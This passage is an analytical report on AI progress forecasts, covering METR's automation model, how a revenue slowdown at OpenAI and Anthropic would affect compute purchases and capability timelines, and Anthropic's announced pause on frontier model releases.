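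Small-scale experiments offer a partial check. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12.0-fold, and better models and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

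That is well below the 3× to 4× a year that others estimate for algorithmic progress. Methods that help more at larger scale would explain the gap, since frontier training runs are millions of times larger than the runs in these experiments. But the experiments also left out reinforcement learning and any methods the labs keep secret, so the gap is weak evidence that gains depend on scale.

The large contribution from data creates a different problem for the proportional rule. Companies improve data partly by collecting more of it, filtering it and paying experts to write it, which costs money but need not use much compute. The equation for algorithmic progress has no term for these activities. A lab with more revenue could buy better data in a year when it couldn't get more chips.

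### METR's simpler timelines model

Kwa's model for METR, published in February 2026, includes the feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues excluded. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do. Software efficiency, S, improves according to

rate of change of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set the weight of labor and compute. Researchers work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as much of their time at 50% automation as it would with no automation, and a hundred times as much at 99%.

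The share of the work that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. With parameters in the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 37% of the work in January 2026, and a 17-fold increase in effective compute raises f from 50% to 73%.

Kwa made several cautious assumptions. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, the unautomated tasks always limit the pace, and AI with superhuman research taste brings no separate gain. Compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and 2× in 2030, after which its growth gradually slows to 1.25× a year. The human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Software efficiency initially improves 5× a year.

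Kwa's median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, although another passage of the same note gives mid-2032. This is within six years, even though he assumes a slowdown in compute around 2030. He gives labor much less weight than the human-labor variant of Whitfill's model does, between 12% and 35% of the total instead of 67%. In the middle of his ranges, going from 50% to 99% automation makes research only about 2.3 times as fast for a given amount of compute.

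The forecast reaches near-full automation quickly mainly because it assumes current growth rates continue. Going from 37% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If compute keeps growing 2.6× a year and efficiency 5×, effective compute grows 13× a year and reaches the required level in September 2031. The simulations give a somewhat later median, presumably because compute growth slows in them and further improvements get harder to find.

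This shortcut also shows how much depends on the disputed link between compute and algorithms. In the table, growth is constant until January 2029, when the growth rate of compute halves from 2.6× to 1.6× a year.

| After January 2029 | Growth in effective compute | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13× a year | September 2031 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms improve as before | 8.1× a year | April 2032 |
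| Compute growth halves, and so does algorithmic progress | 3.6× a year | May 2034 |

The slowdown delays capability by seven months if algorithmic progress doesn't need more compute, and by more than two and a half years if it depends on compute as strictly as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

The effect of capability on automation is even less certain. The date in the first row moves from January 2029 to May 2034 across Kwa's range for how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it hits a wall, by which he means roughly that compute and staffing growth slow around 2030, nobody finds a better type of model, and the labs run out of new things to scale up. Several of these would probably have to happen together, since his forecast already includes slower growth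 in compute and staff.

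## What a revenue slowdown would do to compute and timelines

If the labs' revenue growth fell sharply tomorrow, their compute would probably keep growing for at least a year, because they have already signed contracts for it. The effect on new models would come last. The table gives a rough lag for each step, counted from the month revenue growth falls. These are estimates from recent contracts and market moves, and the later ones are the least certain.

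| Step | Approximate lag |
|---|---|
| The run rate flattens | 1 month |
| Lenders ask for more | Days to 4 months |
| Booked revenue shows the change | 3 to 6 months |
| Labs can leave short-term compute contracts | 3 to 6 months |
| Labs sign fewer new orders | 3 to 12 months |
| Less new capacity opens | 12 to 24 months |
| New models fall behind the old trend | 18 to 30 months |

### From slower sales to fewer chips

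Sales can stall within weeks because most revenue comes from usage fees. Kahn reports that business customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters and then stayed flat for two months.

Lenders had become more cautious before that stall was public, though no major deal had collapsed. The cloud company CoreWeave's bonds, issued in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675%, were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* describes tougher terms for lower-rated borrowers. 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that all four high-yield data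 center bonds since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten leading deals in the previous twelve months.

Higher interest rates alone would reduce compute only modestly. A supplier that borrows the full cost of its chips for five years needs about 14% more rent at 15% interest than at 9.675%. The effect is larger when borrowing costs approach the return a project can earn (12% in one of 董's examples), because the developer then has no reason to build.

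Capacity that already has funding keeps arriving. Lenders are releasing the money for Anthropic's first large TPU deal in stages, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are the main exception. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that either side could end the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could therefore give up a lot of compute within half a year. It plans to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity anyway, so leaving these contracts might cut its spending more than its compute.

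A slowdown would mainly reduce new orders, but it could also affect existing commitments. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that is due before October 2027. The rest is a quarter of everything Anthropic has committed to pay after that date. Tighter lending could remove some of this capacity even if Anthropic still wanted it and could pay. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility.

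Labs would also have to decide how to use the chips they have. Suppose a lab uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers, and its contracts will double the total to 200. Research would get 120 units if customer demand also doubles, but could get 160 if demand stays flat. Flat sales could therefore speed up research for a year or so, provided the lab can afford chips that bring in no revenue.

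A lab that needs cash would do the reverse, moving research chips to paying work or renting them out. In 2026, xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. Research is probably the larger use of compute at Anthropic, and so the easier one to cut. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure may be too high, since Anthropic's accounts show only about $9 billion for all compute and infrastructure in those months, but research is the larger use on either figure. The $2.4 billion may also leave out free use.

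### What softens the blow

Flat capital spending still buys new chips each year, so, as Epoch AI notes, it can keep increasing the stock of compute for years. Buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, triple the number a year earlier, so they added about 13.3 million that year. If they spent the same amount in each following year, on chips that improved 1.3× annually, and retired nothing, the stock would grow 1.87× in the first year, 1.60× in the second and 1.49× in the third. Annual growth in world compute would take many years to slow to 1.3×, the pace of chip improvement.

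A glut would also make compute cheaper. If rental prices returned to their level before the 30% rise in 2026, a fixed budget would buy 1.3 times as much compute. With chips also improving 1.3×, a lab could raise its compute by about 1.7× in one year without spending more. It could do this only once, and only with money not already committed under older contracts. Anthropic has committed most of its budget for years, so it would benefit less than a buyer with cash and few obligations.

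Google and Meta could keep building with their advertising profits. Google's cloud business uses about half of its AI compute, so if outside labs rented less, Google could give more chips to its own lab, DeepMind. Investors already treat the large companies' debt differently. The extra yield they demand on it rose by only about 0.25 percentage points in 2026, according to 董, while CoreWeave's yield rose by more than five points. A revenue slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore affect which labs lead more than how fast the frontier advances.

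Anthropic has some protection of its own. In December 2025 Amodei said the company planned around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its expectations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said this before Anthropic signed many of its largest deals, so it is weak evidence that those deals are equally cautious. The company's cash is better evidence of protection. Its share offering in November raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Together with its existing cash and credit lines, that covers more than three years of payments at the level due by September 2027. Under its firmest cloud contracts, Anthropic also pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, as Sean points out, so a late data center delays payment.

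### What makes it worse

Fixed payments become a heavier burden as soon as revenue growth slows. The table starts from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion and compares a year of revenue with the payments due in the twelve months to September 2027. The last column counts only the $45.8 billion that Cape Fear Advisors classed as longer-term commitments. It excludes SpaceX and the conditional deals.

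| Change in run rate over the year | Revenue for the year | All payments, share of revenue | Longer-term payments, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | $147 billion | 48% | 31% |
| Grows 1.5× | $100 billion | 71% | 46% |
| Stays flat | $81 billion | 87% | 57% |
| Falls by a quarter | $70 billion | 100% | 65% |

Anthropic could survive a year of flat revenue fairly comfortably by dropping SpaceX's compute. Compute would then take about the same share of revenue as in the third quarter of 2026, when, Nolan reports, the company's operating loss was only $567 million.

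The following years would be much harder, because Anthropic's commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. If revenue stayed at $81 billion and other costs at about $30 billion a year, Anthropic would be short by roughly $66 billion a year, and its present funds would run out around the end of 2030. It would surely cancel whatever commitments it could before then.

OpenAI has less time. According to figures in Forlini, it expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. But its plan to spend $750 billion on compute through 2030 implies that compute spending will rise from $50 billion in 2026 to about $79 billion in 2027. If revenue and other costs stayed flat, OpenAI would burn $74 billion a year and its money would last less than two years. It is already struggling to complete a $20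 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its target valuation.

The labs also depend on many of the same lenders and suppliers. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to finance data centers for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG helped lead about $63 billion of loans for Oracle's data center projects, including the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program. All three banks have become more cautious about such lending. A bad loan to one lab's supplier could therefore raise borrowing costs for the other lab.

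Suppliers also depend on the labs. SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. When the news of OpenAI's stall broke on December 4, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though Jensen Huang's Senate testimony the day before had also unsettled investors. CoreWeave also rents capacity to Anthropic, so a problem at OpenAI could weaken one of Anthropic's suppliers.

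### Three scenarios

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. In the baseline, compute grows 4× a year and time horizons double every four months, which is close to METR's figure for recent models. Over two years, six doublings would lengthen a 16-hour time horizon to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

If growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues derived, the same six doublings take

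years = 2 × log(4) ÷ log(g)

where g is the growth factor of compute. In the mild scenario, the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, which keeps tripling every year. In the moderate one, their spending grows about 1.5× a year. In the severe one, spending is flat and compute grows only as fast as chips improve.

The last two columns relax the rule by letting algorithmic progress continue whatever happens to compute. Both use a baseline in which algorithms improve 3.5× a year, so effective compute grows 14× a year. In the final column, algorithmic progress is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 12× a year.

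| Scenario | Compute growth | Proportional rule | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4× | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Mild | 3× | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Moderate | 2× | 4.0 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Severe | 1.3× | 10.6 years | 3.5 years | 1.9 years |

In the severe scenario, the assumption about algorithms matters most. Flat spending delays the milestone by more than eight years under the strict rule, but by a year and a half if algorithms keep improving at their old pace. If AI agents doubled that pace without needing more compute for experiments, the milestone would arrive slightly sooner than in the baseline. This is the most speculative column. Anthropic's recent acceleration came while its compute was growing quickly, so it is poor evidence of what a lab could do with a flat budget.

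Human researchers would probably not make up for much of the slowdown in compute. Even if hiring continues as before, counting staff barely weakens the proportional rule. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that the same investment pays for both staff and chips. A fall in revenue could therefore slow both hiring and chip purchases, in which case the proportional rule would apply in full.

The results also depend on the choice of baseline. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, six doublings take 3.5 years with 4× compute growth, 7 years with 2× and more than 18 with 1.3×. Growth in compute doesn't seem to explain the faster pace, so applying the proportional rule to it may exaggerate the delays.

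All of these times are measured from when compute growth slows, which may be later than when revenue slows. Suppose revenue stalls in January 2027 but compute keeps growing 4× a year until July 2028. By then, four and a half of the six doublings will have happened, so the strict rule applies only to the remaining one and a half, as the next table shows.

| Compute growth after July 2028 | Six doublings complete | Delay |
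|---|---|---|
| 4× | January 2029 | None |
| 3× | February 2029 | 1–2 months |
| 2× | July 2029 | 6 months |
| 1.3× | Early 2031 | About 2 years |

A revenue slowdown in 2027 would have little effect on forecasts for 2028, even under the rule least favorable to progress, but it would greatly change forecasts for the 2030s.

### Telling the causes apart

Flat revenue can mean that customers have bought as much AI as they want, that a lab has no more compute to sell, or that the lab is keeping its best models off the market. The outlook for capability is very different in each case, even though the revenue figures may look the same.

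| | Saturated demand | Shortage of compute | Deliberate hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of renting AI chips | Falls | Rises | Changes little |
| Access to current models | Easy, with price cuts | Tight usage limits or higher prices | Unchanged |
| Effect of a better model on total sales | Small | Small until capacity opens | Unknown until release |
| Models inside the lab | Close to public ones | Close to public ones | Further ahead of public ones |
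| Capability over the next year | Little change, or faster if research gets idle chips | Slower if customers get research chips | Slower only if the lab also holds back training or research |
| Capability after two years | Slower, as new orders shrink | Recovers as data centers open | Depends on how long the hold lasts |

OpenAI's stall is weak evidence that demand is saturated across the whole market, because it is a stall at one lab. Landymore reports that insiders attributed it to customers not increasing their spending, but OpenAI told Forlini that its revenue run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Saturation would be a better explanation if sales stalled at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, after each had released a stronger model, while chip rental prices fell. Until then, the stall is evidence about OpenAI's future compute more than about the frontier's.

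Anthropic's slower third quarter shows some signs of a compute shortage. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because it bought expensive short-term compute, which a company with spare capacity would have no reason to do. But it also cut prices, which a company short of capacity would normally avoid. Competition may have forced some of the cuts. Others may be deliberate, since Anthropic has been offering business customers discounts in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Such discounts reduce revenue now but make a later collapse in revenue less likely.

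If a compute shortage is causing the slowdown, weak revenue understates both demand and capability, and sales should pick up when new data centers open. Research could still suffer in the meantime. A lab that moves a quarter of its research chips to serving customers loses that compute immediately, whereas a fall in chip orders would take much longer to reduce research compute by as much.

Anthropic began a deliberate hold in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Current models remain on sale, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next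 frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

The pause on releases keeps stronger models from customers but doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from developing or using them. The six-week training delay does slow development. Six weeks is about a third of one doubling in the baseline above, but the loss should be smaller because other research continues. Losing 100 specialists from capability work could matter more if their projects last well beyond January.

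A company with weak sales could call its problem a safety pause, so an announcement alone doesn't prove that a hold is voluntary. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but he is an interested party. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, which suggests that investors didn't read it as a sign of weak demand. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could provide better evidence if they can publish how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones.

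A long pause could cause an ordinary revenue slowdown. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If the pause lasts past the spring of 2027, the company will have few models that new, and customers who want something better may go to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying for the compute it has ordered for 2027, so the lost sales would first reduce its orders for 2028 and later.
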